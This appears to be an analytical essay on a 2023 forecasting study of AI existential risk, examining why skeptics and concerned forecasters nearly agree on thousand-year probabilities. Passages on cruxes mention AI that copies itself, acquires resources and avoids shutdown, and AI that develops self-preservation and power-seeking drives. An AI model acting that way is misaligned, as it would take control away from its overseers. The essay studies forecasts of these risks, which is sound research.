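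These estimates are weak evidence that people's probabilities are insensitive to the horizon or the harm. Rees was writing about the survival of civilization, which could collapse without humanity dying out. Ord's estimate includes disasters that people survive. The Oxford figure came from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. The estimates span almost a quarter of a century, and Leslie might have been less worried than Rees. To test for insensitivity, researchers need to ask the same people about several horizons, or ask randomly chosen groups about one each, as in the Syrian experiment. A collection of well-known estimates also leaves out people who thought the risk too small to write a book about.

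### Testing the 2023 forecasters

The skeptics in the 2023 study clearly gave some weight to the time horizon. Their median probability for the bad-outcome cluster rose from 7.6% by 2100 to 30% by 3023, or to nearly 40% if we add up the figures for each period.

We can compare their sensitivity to the horizon with that of the forecasters in the Syrian experiment by using the accumulated hazard, which is the sum of the yearly rates and equals −ln(1 − P) for a cumulative probability P. The accumulated hazard doubles each time the horizon doubles if the danger is constant, and stays the same if the horizon makes no difference to the answer. The table gives its average growth per doubling of the horizon, calculated from the answers.

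| Forecast | Growth per doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant danger | 2.00 times |
| Superforecasters on Syria | 1.69 times |
| Skeptics on AI, using the sum of the periods | 1.65 times |
| Skeptics on AI, using the published 30% | 1.50 times |
| Concerned group on AI | 1.05 times |
| Ordinary forecasters on Syria | 1.03 times |
| No response to the horizon | 1.00 times |

The skeptics responded to the horizon about as much as superforecasters did in the Syrian case, or somewhat less. The comparison is rough, because months in a civil war are a poor guide to centuries of AI. But it means the skeptics' answers show no sign of the gross neglect of the horizon found among ordinary forecasters. If their response was still too weak, the effect over a thousand years could be considerable. At the superforecasters' rate of 1.69 per doubling of the horizon, 7.6% by 2100 would become 42%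 by 3023. If the danger stayed constant, it would become 64%.

The concerned group's answers look almost exactly like those of the ordinary forecasters. Their probability rose only from 35% to 40% over an extra 923 years, which we would expect if they had ignored the horizon or if they thought the danger would arrive soon and then pass. The second explanation fits better because FRI made participants give a separate probability for each later period. People who had merely forgotten about the later centuries would have had to notice them at this point, yet the concerned group's figures were very low. The group's median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans also supports the second explanation, even if the wording shifted that date by a decade or two. So the flatness of the concerned group's forecast probably reflects an opinion about AI.

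The same format makes the skeptics' result less impressive. Listing several periods is a known remedy for scale insensitivity. The forecasting instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) suggest that anyone estimating a company's chance of bankruptcy should produce consistent figures for one, two and five years. In the Syrian experiment superforecasters had to think of other periods themselves, whereas FRI listed the periods for its participants. A total that rises when someone fills in more lines shows that the person noticed the extra lines, but not that they considered how long each period was.

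The skeptics may therefore still have given 20% for the last 823 years without considering the annual risk it implied. FRI could have tested this by ending the last period in 2500 or 5000 instead. A skeptic who expected the danger to fade would have changed their answer by an amount that depended on how quickly they expected it to fade, while one who thought of the period only as "later" would have said 20% each time.

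Both groups gave higher probabilities to broader categories of harm by 2100. The skeptics' answers rose more than sixtyfold from existential catastrophe to the full cluster, so they were evidently paying close attention to what each question covered. The concerned group's answers rose only from 20% to 35%, which fits their view that an AI takeover would probably kill most people. Neither group showed the reversal that AI Impacts found, in which a narrower outcome got a higher probability than a broader one.

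But this evidence covers only the years before 2100. A skeptic who distinguished carefully between extinction and misery in this century might have stopped doing so for the year 2700, when both are equally hard to picture. If so, that skeptic would have given a probability near 30% for extinction alone.

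## Why uncertain forecasters give middling numbers

Survey participants who can't picture the year 2700 still have to give a number. Most avoid 0% and 100% and choose something in between, and the less they know about the subject, the less their number depends on it. If the skeptics and the concerned participants both felt unable to predict beyond the next century or two, this habit could have brought their thousand-year answers closer together.

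Shrinkage happens when uncertainty moves a person's stated probability toward a default or middling value. It can happen because people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know", or because random errors near the end of a scale have more room to go toward the middle. People who doubt their own reasoning may also stay close to a starting guess, or spread their probability over the categories a form lists. These causes lead to different numbers, so we can check each against the survey.

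### Fifty percent as "I don't know"

When surveys ask for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, surprisingly many people answer exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use when they have no idea. In two studies, the excess of 50s appeared when people could write any number they liked, but vanished when they chose from a scale that showed the possible answers.

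Some people who answer 50 do think the chances are even, so deleting every 50 would throw away good answers. But keeping them all makes rare events look too likely. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked at redistributing the excess 50s across the other answers in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*.

In a group of eleven, a few people who answer 50% because they have no idea can move the median a long way. Suppose eight skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 45%, and the other three answer 50%. The median of all eleven is 30%, but the median of the eight who had an opinion is 12.5%.

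The format of the thousand-year question makes 50 less likely as a default answer. Someone with no opinion could write 50 beside "none", but would still have to divide the other 50 among the three periods. The skeptics had also just given median answers as low as 0.01% for outcomes they thought very unlikely, so they didn't write 50 by reflex.

Open-ended answers can still be informative. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, compared several ways of answering and found that people's probabilities correlated with their health behavior and outcomes whichever way they answered. Visual scales did slightly better than open-ended questions, but an ordinary visual scale is little use for very small chances. On a ten-centimeter line, the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 would be about a tenth of a millimeter from the zero end.

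### Errors near the end of the scale

Random mistakes can also produce middling numbers, even when people are as likely to err in one direction as the other. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance might say so a third of the time, state odds ten times too high a third of the time, and state odds ten times too low the rest of the time. Their answers would be 1%, 9.2% and 0.1%, which average 3.4%. That is more than triple what they believe, because there is so little room for error below 1%. If they believed 50%, the same errors would give 50%, 91% and 9%, which still average 50%.

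In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error can make the same judgments look either too cautious or too confident, depending on how researchers group them. People's average answers look too close to the middle when researchers group events by how often they really happen, but grouping events by the answers people gave makes the same people look overconfident, because random error made some of those answers extreme.

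The rise in the average doesn't explain the skeptics' 30% well, because FRI reported medians, and the median in the example is still 1%. But the point about extreme answers does apply to the study, because FRI picked people for their unusually high or low estimates of AI risk by 2100. Some of those estimates may have been unusual partly by chance, or because of how someone read the question. Those influences wouldn't carry over to a different question, so we should expect the two groups to be somewhat closer on almost anything else FRI asked them.

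But chance probably explains little of the gap. Nineteen of the 22 participants ended the eight weeks within a factor of three of their first estimate, according to the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published. The participants could remember their earlier answers, so this isn't a clean test of reliability, but they don't seem to have chosen numbers at random.

### Doubt and the pull of a default

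People can also give middling answers because they don't trust their own reasoning. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied this doubt in choices between gambles, conclusions from evidence and forecasts of economic variables. People who felt less sure gave answers that varied less with the probabilities involved and stayed closer to an intermediate value.

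That intermediate value can come from the question itself. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reports that people's stated beliefs depend on an uninformative default that the question's design suggests to them. The effect appeared in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official measures of expected inflation. It persisted when participants had good financial reasons to report their true beliefs. FRI couldn't have rewarded its participants based on what happens by 3023.

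A simple equation describes the pull. It uses log-odds, the scale on which the gap between the groups' forecasts for the bad-outcome cluster fell from 1.88 for 2100 to 0.44 for 3023:

stated log-odds = w × private log-odds + (1 − w) × default log-odds

The private log-odds are the answer a person would give from their own reasoning alone. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much they trust that reasoning. If two people have the same default and the same w, the default cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, so the gap between their stated log-odds is w times the gap between their private ones. Two people who strongly disagree can therefore give almost the same answer if both have little trust in their own reasoning.

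If the groups' private views of the cluster were as far apart for 3023 as for 2100, w would have to fall to 0.44/1.88 of its 2100 value, or slightly less than a quarter, to explain the agreement.

That is a large fall, but a sensible person might make it. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider people who care about the future as much as the present but see it less clearly. These people combine a noisy impression of a future event with what they would have expected without it, and they give the impression less weight when it is noisier. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the horizon T, the weight is

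w(T) = 1/(1 + rT)

where r is the variance added per year, divided by the variance of the person's prior expectations. Gabaix and Laibson used this to explain why patient people can seem impatient. Applied to the survey, an r of about 0.0048 gives the required fall. A forecaster would then give their own reasoning 73% of the weight for 2100, half for a date 207 years away and 17% for 3023.

### Which default would produce 40% and 30%?

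Shrinkage has to explain both the answers and the gap between them. Someone with no information about a yes-or-no question might start from 50%. Someone given FRI's four lines, three of which describe bad outcomes, might start with 25% on each, for a 75% chance of a bad outcome. The table shows what the equation predicts if w falls by the required amount and private log-odds stay the same.

| Default chance of a bad outcome by 3023 | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
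|---|---|---|
| 75%, an equal split over four lines | 67% | 56% |
| 50%, a yes-or-no question | 46% | 36% |
| 42%, chosen to fit the survey | 40% | 30% |
| Survey answers | 40% | 30% |

The equal split fits poorly. The yes-or-no default is about six percentage points too high for each group, which isn't bad for such a crude model. The 42% fits perfectly because it was chosen to fit, and forecasters have no obvious reason to start from it.

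These predictions also assume that an extra 923 years doesn't change anyone's private view, which is hard to believe. Suppose both groups privately expected the danger to continue at its pre-2100 rate. Their private probabilities for 3023 would be 99.6% and 64%, which are 5.0 apart in log-odds. To bring the stated answers within 0.44 of each other, w would have to be 9% and the default about 27%. The thousand-year answers would then reflect almost nothing of what the participants thought about AI, and shrinkage would have lowered them instead of raising them.

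Between the two horizons, the skeptics' log-odds rose by 1.65 and the concerned group's by 0.21. A pull toward the middle would have this effect, because the skeptics started much further from it. The skeptics' log-odds would also rise more if they believed AI will become dangerous later than the concerned group expects. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

The answers for the separate periods are more useful. The groups were furthest apart on the most distant period, 2200 to 3023, where their medians of 1% and 20% differ by 3.2 in log-odds, compared with 1.5 for the 22nd century and 1.9 for the years before 2100. If people trust their own reasoning less the further ahead they look, the groups should have been closest on that period.

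The concerned group's 1% is especially hard to explain. Suppose its members started from 25% for that line and gave their own reasoning slightly less than a quarter of the weight. To end up at 1%, they would have had to privately believe that the chance of a bad outcome in those eight centuries was about one in nine million. They much more likely had a definite opinion, such as that the matter will be settled long before 2200, and reported it.

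Shrinkage could still have affected the totals if participants chose them first. A skeptic might have settled on about 30% overall and then divided it among the periods. FRI listed the periods before "none", but participants may not have answered in that order.

The 2022 tournament also gives little support to the idea that forecasts converge merely because they concern the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. But the tournament's long-run questions ended in 2100, and the tendency to converge may become strong only for later dates.

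### Four lines on a form

People's stated probabilities tend toward an equal split over whatever categories a question lists, a bias called partition dependence. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start with equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjust them too little. Across five studies, they found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

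The starting point depends entirely on the list of options. If FRI had asked only whether one of the six outcomes would happen by 3023, an equal split would give 50%. Its actual list of three periods and "none" gives 75%, and a list of ten centuries and "none" would give 91%.

To calculate how strong the effect could have been, suppose each stated probability is a weighted average of the person's own view and an equal split of 25% on each line. If the equal split had a weight of 20%, every line would get at least 5%, even for an outcome the person thought impossible. The concerned group's 1% for the last period therefore limits the weight to 4% for that group. The skeptics' lowest figure, 7.6%, allows a weight of up to 30%. At that weight, their own probability of a bad outcome by 3023 would be only about 11%, and the equal split would have added the other 19 percentage points.

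That extreme case is unlikely, because it would mean the skeptics privately gave a bad outcome only about a 0.1% chance before 2100. Yet they had just assigned probabilities to eleven outcomes for that period, and their medians for the six bad ones added up to the same 7.6%. They probably reused that figure for the next question.

The skeptics also did not spread their probability evenly over the eleven outcomes. An equal split would have given each outcome about 9%, but their median for unintended extinction was 0.01%. By the same calculation as before, the equal split could have had a weight of at most about a thousandth in that answer.

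The list could still have affected the periods after 2100, for which the skeptics had much less evidence. If they carried over 7.6% for the first period, they had 92.4% to divide among the other three lines, and an equal split would give each about 31%. If they gave that split a weight of 20%, their combined probability for the two later periods would rise from about 25% to the 32% they reported. A seven-point effect would matter, but most of the skeptics' probability would remain.

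### Skeptics who hedged upward

The written comments contain more direct evidence of shrinkage, though all of it concerns 2100. One skeptic first gave existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance, then worked through questions based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the path to an AI catastrophe into steps. This produced an estimate of about 0.002%, a hundredth of the original.

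The skeptic admitted to "hedging up" because the date was "too far away in time to have any idea what will happen", and because they disliked forecasting 0% and felt that the answer shouldn't have so many significant digits. After noticing this, the skeptic lowered the estimate only to 0.1%, still about fifty times the calculated figure. With a default of 50%, the equation gives the calculation a weight of 57% before the change and 64% after it.

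The hedge may have been wise, because multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives the chance of only one path to catastrophe, and a forecaster who is a little too optimistic at each step ends up far too optimistic overall. But if this person had no idea what would happen over 77 years, a thousand years must have been even harder to forecast.

Other skeptics also raised their estimates because of uncertainty. One went from 0.05% to 0.07%, noting that 77 years is a very long time to forecast with certainty. Another went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". A third went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because they were uncertain where AI development would go. That third forecaster's final estimate was the middle one in the group, so the skeptics' published median of 0.12% is this one hedged estimate.

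None of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said the future was too uncertain for a high estimate. This may be because their estimates were already closer to the middle, where there is less reason to hedge.

Forecasters can also use other participants' forecasts as a default, instead of a number on the form. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. Other participants' opinions may contain real information, but adjusting toward them would also make answers within the same project more alike than people's separate reasoning would justify.

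A forecaster may have little basis for choosing one very low probability over another. One skeptic, whose estimate rose from one in a hundred million to one in a million, described an endless argument about how many zeros to use and admitted that the final choice had very little logic behind it.

### When the same people answer in odds

The strongest evidence that the answer format matters comes from an experiment FRI ran on members of the public alongside the 2022 tournament. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% for all causes and 2% for AI, close to the answers of the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

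In a follow-up survey, FRI first showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

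For AI, the second answer was 600,000 times smaller than the first, although nobody had given these people a new argument about AI. That is a change of about 13 in log-odds, two and a half times the distance between the skeptics and the concerned group on existential catastrophe by 2100.

FRI changed the comparison events and the answer format together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People usually see percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, where most are between 5% and 95%, and they hear "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. Either format could therefore suggest a range of suitable answers, and so could the list of rare events.

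Another test suggests that the list of comparison events influenced respondents' answers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says that FRI removed the lowest comparison events for some respondents, and several then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have had no specific probability in mind and meant only "very unlikely". If so, 1 in 30 million measures their beliefs no better than 2% does.

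Karger also recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. Others see the same number as a reason to stop building the technology.

The participants in the 2023 study may not change their answers this much. Superforecasters regularly work with probabilities, and most of the concerned participants had already thought about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public on near-term questions. But FRI had not tried the experiment on either group when Karger described it in 2024.

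Even a much smaller effect would widen the gap on existential catastrophe by 2100. If the new format lowered the skeptics' 0.12% by a factor of ten and left the concerned group's 20% unchanged, the gap would grow from 5.3 to 7.6 in log-odds. The effect on the thousand-year agreement is less clear. The skeptics might have kept their answer of 30%, which is well within the range where percentages work. But if some of them chose 30% because it seemed modest on a scale from 0 to 100, comparison events could have lowered it a great deal and ended the agreement.

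Researchers can test which formats work best without waiting centuries by asking about risks whose frequency they know, such as death by lightning or by a falling fridge. Karger mentioned one such project, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others about unlikely events.

### When a middling answer is the right one

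Shrinkage need not be a mistake. A doctor who gets a surprising result from an unreliable test should change the diagnosis only a little, and a forecaster with weak evidence about the year 3000 should likewise stay close to what they would have said without it. The people in Gabaix and Laibson's model do this, and they make the best possible use of what they know. On this view, 30% and 40% may be good answers, and they are close because neither group knows much about the distant future.

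This defense needs a sensible default, and ignorance alone doesn't supply one. Splitting probability equally among possible outcomes gives 50%, 75% or 91%, depending on how someone divides the future into outcomes. The default must also be consistent across dates. A person who starts from 50% for a bad outcome by 2100 and 50% for one by 3023 has assigned zero probability to it first happening in the 923 years between.

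The two groups also had very different expectations when they lacked detailed evidence. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If people fall back on such assumptions when they are uncertain, greater uncertainty should move the groups toward different defaults, and their forecasts might never converge.

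A concerned participant, called Teshi in the study, said that skeptics tend to list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose each list has four items, and both people are so unsure that they give every item 50%. The skeptic gets a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned person gets 94%, so being unsure about every item doesn't lead either of them to a middling number.

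Shrinkage can explain the thousand-year answers only if both groups set aside these opposite starting points and adopted nearly the same one. They may have done so, since it is hard to list the steps to a disaster in the year 2700, and forecasters who can't list the steps have no probabilities for each step to multiply. But the concerned group gave very low figures for the later centuries, which suggests that its members were still using their own view of AI.

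A 30% estimate implies the same expected harm whether it comes from knowledge or ignorance, so it supports the same precautions today. But its source affects the value of learning more. A skeptic who says 30% after long study should expect most new evidence to change the estimate only slightly. One who says 30% for lack of a better number has good reason to fund research, since it could show that the estimate is far too high or far too low.

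## When agreement is evidence of shared knowledge

Two witnesses who pick out the same suspect strengthen the case against that person, unless one heard the name from the other or the police showed them both a single photograph. Agreement between forecasters works the same way. The concerned group's 40% and the skeptics' 30% are informative about AI only if each group based its figure on evidence about AI.

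Agreement between two groups supports a claim only if each group has evidence that bears on the claim, their errors are not strongly correlated, and they would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is that AI is a serious long-run danger, and we start out 50% confident in it. If the groups would give similar figures 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, their agreement should raise our confidence to 89%. If the form of the question would instead lead them to similar figures 60% of the time even when the claim is false, our confidence should rise only to 57%.

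### What else could explain a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we can infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Luck is one rival explanation, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped watch. People may also agree for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, in 1956 leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject. People may also share a bias, or have different biases that lead them to the same mistake.

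The main worry about the thousand-year figures is that different biases produced similar estimates. A skeptic might have reached 30% by hedging upward from a much lower number, while a concerned participant might have reached 40% by giving little thought to the later centuries. Faked agreement is less of a worry because nobody had an obvious motive for it.

Miller gives three conditions that make shared knowledge the best explanation for agreement. The people who agree must use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, several different lines of evidence must seem to support their conclusion, and the group must be socially diverse. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

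FRI's participants do best on diversity, since the study brought together superforecasters and AI safety researchers with opposed views. They do worse on lines of evidence, because the reasons they gave were mostly about this century. They do worst on common standards, as their arguments show.

Miller's account also concerns communities whose members have agreed to let a view stand as their shared position. The 22 participants never did this; they filled in a survey, and FRI calculated the medians. People who answer a survey separately may understand its wording differently, in which case rewording it could make their agreement disappear.

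### How little a dependent forecaster adds

A second opinion is worth less when it is likely to be wrong in the same way as the first. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller, sometimes much smaller, number of independent ones.

The simplest case has n equally accurate forecasters, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of any two. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent forecasters:

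n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, even a million forecasters are worth only two independent ones.

Suppose errors within each group in the 2023 study have a correlation of 0.6. Eleven people then provide about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. The amount of information the other eleven add depends on the correlation between the two groups' errors, which varies across these calculations.

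| Correlation between the groups' errors | Value of all 22, in independent forecasters | Added by the second group |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | less than 0.1 |

Nobody knows the true correlations, because nobody can measure errors about the year 3023. They are probably high within each group, because people who share one opinion about AI tend to share others. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn AIs off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster worried about catastrophe and believed that advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Only about 10% of the people Field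 contacted responded, and correlated beliefs don't necessarily produce correlated errors. But if one of these shared beliefs is wrong, it is likely to lead everyone who holds it to the same mistake.

The two groups' errors could be negatively or positively correlated. The groups disagreed so strongly about 2100 that their errors about AI may run in opposite directions, as in the table's first row, which would make agreement between them unusually informative. But both groups answered the same questions on the same form, so any error caused by the form would affect both. They also shared some evidence. The skeptics prepared by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that argues for taking AI risk seriously, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. If two people have each read 100 reports and 80 of them are the same, they have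 read only 120 different reports between them.

### Opinions that merge and questions that change

Forecasts can converge because people learn. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who see the same growing body of evidence will, with probability one, come to agree about what they will see next. Both must update by Bayes' rule, and neither may rule out anything the other considers possible. If P and Q are their probabilities and x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far, then as n grows

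sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

The left side is the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event A.

Suppose two people watch someone toss a bent coin. One first expects 10% heads and the other 90%, and each holds this view as firmly as if it came from ten earlier tosses. After ten tosses with four heads, their estimates are 25% and 65%. After a thousand tosses with 400 heads, they are 39.7% and 40.5%. Their agreement is strong evidence about the coin, because they would have converged on a different number if the coin had a different bias.

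People can also learn from each other's opinions. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. If Ann says 20% and Ben still says 0.1% after hearing her, Ann learns that his evidence is strong enough to withstand hers, and she should revise her figure.

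The participants in the 2023 study read each other's forecasts and reasons and still disagreed strongly about 2100, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups started from different priors, got little new evidence from their discussions, and did not trust each other's reasoning enough to revise much.

The groups' thousand-year figures are closer together than their figures for 2100 because FRI asked a different question, not because of either kind of learning. FRI published only one set of answers to the thousand-year question, so there was no earlier gap for the discussions to close, and the estimates for 2100 hardly changed.

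Changing the question can make almost anyone agree. Two doctors may dispute whether a patient will survive the year and still agree that the patient will be dead in a century. That agreement reflects shared knowledge about human mortality, not about the disease. But a new question can also reveal a relevant belief that people already shared, and the participants' reasons are the best evidence of whether the thousand-year question did so.

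### What the two groups had in common

Both groups gave about a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100, which is the best evidence of real common ground. The skeptics' low estimates of catastrophe this century did not come from expecting AI to stall.

Many of the skeptics thought instead that the danger would take a long time to develop. Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed the skeptics' written reasons and interviewed three of them again to find out why they expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that displaces humans. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. An AI might do 95% of mental work and still depend on humans for the rest. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than AI's cognitive abilities, which would limit AI's control over physical resources. Two skeptics doubted that AI could get much further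 by reading text, and said they would change their minds if it learned from sensory data as humans do. Others pointed to how long companies and consumers take to adopt anything new.

The skeptic called James said that a question about the 22nd to 24th centuries would be substantially different, and listed three delays: very advanced AI would take longer to arrive, it would then need time to become misaligned, and "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans". Blake thought people would probably eventually build AI that could create extinction-level technology, but probably not within 77 years. Another skeptic wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

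Some concerned participants took these delays seriously. Quentin, for example, said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy. If concerned participants accepted longer delays, or skeptics accepted shorter ones, the two groups' forecasts for this century would move closer together, as in the timing model described earlier.

The groups also agreed on some warning signs. One was an AI that writes and deploys better AI software without being asked. All eight concerned participants who considered it said it would make them more worried, as did nine of the ten skeptics.

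Although the two groups expected similarly capable AI, they had very different ideas of what it would do to the world. FRI also asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest skeptic forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. The 2070 deadline may explain part of this gap, since powerful AI might arrive between 2070 and 2100. But the skeptics also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without people deploying it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

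### What would change their minds

The researchers looked for the sources of the disagreement by asking about cruxes. In this study, a crux is a question, usually answerable by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four questions for about an hour of work each.

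For each possible crux, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They used these numbers to estimate how far apart any two participants would be after learning whether the event happened.

The question expected to narrow disagreement most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake, a skeptic, gave a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave 22.9%. This gap of 22.7 percentage points would grow to about 30.3 if testers found these abilities and shrink to about 19.2 if they didn't. Blake and Yael's combined forecasts give a 22% chance of a positive finding,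 so the average gap afterward would be about 21.7 points, or 4% to 5% smaller. The researchers measured disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of percentage points and put the expected narrowing at 5.35%.

Most of this narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if testers found nothing. Blake would hardly move in either case.

The narrowing is small partly for mathematical reasons. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. And if an event by 2030 were likely to settle their disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. So the 5% figure doesn't show that the groups have nothing in common.

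The choice of cruxes is more revealing. The two groups' lists of the five most informative questions had none in common. The concerned group's list included a war between major powers, METR's findings and a solution to aligning AI with human intentions. The skeptics' list included new technologies capable of killing everyone, an AI that influenced an election on its own, and developers shutting down an expensive AI because it had sought power. With so few participants, the exact order is uncertain, especially for the skeptics.

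The only similarity was that each group cared most about whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential catastrophe, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all. The skeptics would instead change their estimates if superforecasters became much more worried.

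We can also use the cruxes to test whether the groups mainly disagree about timing. If they do, skeptics who learned that AI was advancing much faster than they expected should move most of the way toward the concerned group. These are participants' median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if each event happened.

| If this happened | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
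| No condition, at the start of the study | 25% | 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030 | 25% | 0.20% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI unasked by 2030 | 30% | 0.21% |
| The computing power AI needs for the same performance falls a hundredfold in a month by 2030 | 32% | 0.30% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 26% | 0.50% |
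| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1.0% |

The skeptics' forecasts would move in the expected direction but stay far below the concerned group's. Even after the METR finding, the concerned group's odds would be 33 times the skeptics', and an appendix to the study gives the skeptics' median in that case as 0.25% instead of 1%. The robotics result is especially hard to reconcile with a dispute about timing, because slow progress in robotics was one of the skeptics' main reasons for expecting delay.

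This test has weaknesses. Some questions had as few as five respondents in a group. Participants may have pictured different events, since a skeptic asked to imagine an AI that resists shutdown might think of a harmless case that barely qualifies. No question covered the next thousand years, so a skeptic could learn that AI was ahead of schedule and still expect the danger to come after 2100. But if the two groups had the same theory of the danger and differed only about dates, we would expect early progress to close more of the gap.

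### What counts as evidence

At the end of the study, each group could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well. They still disagreed about how much weight such arguments should have, but not because they misunderstood each other.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would soon die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter. The skeptics trusted base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought that AI would change the world too much for base rates to be a good guide.

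On a recorded call, Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant, that theories of disaster don't allow for the world's complexity and that reality usually overwhelms them. Wesley accepted that the future could surprise everyone but asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley pointed out that if someone rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, humans would be alive in very few of the results. Blake agreed that current safeguards did not seem sufficient and was not sure people would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how this fit with Blake's forecast of about one in a thousand.

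Differences like these can keep people disagreeing even when they see the same events. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and people who interpret a finding differently can move further apart in their estimates before they converge. Participants disagreed this way about very fast economic growth. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Both groups included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some of the eight who would lower it thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

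The groups therefore did not meet Miller's condition of common standards for this century, the period whose evidence they discussed at length. They may have used more similar standards for later centuries, but only because neither group had much evidence to apply them to.

### Separating bias, information and noise

Forecasting researchers have a way to find out whether people's probabilities reflect knowledge, but it requires known outcomes. In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published a model that divides the sources of accuracy and error into bias, information and noise. It treats each event as depending on a hidden quantity, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect impression of this quantity, Z, and turns it into a probability. The model defines the three parts as

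bias = E(Z) − E(Z*)

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

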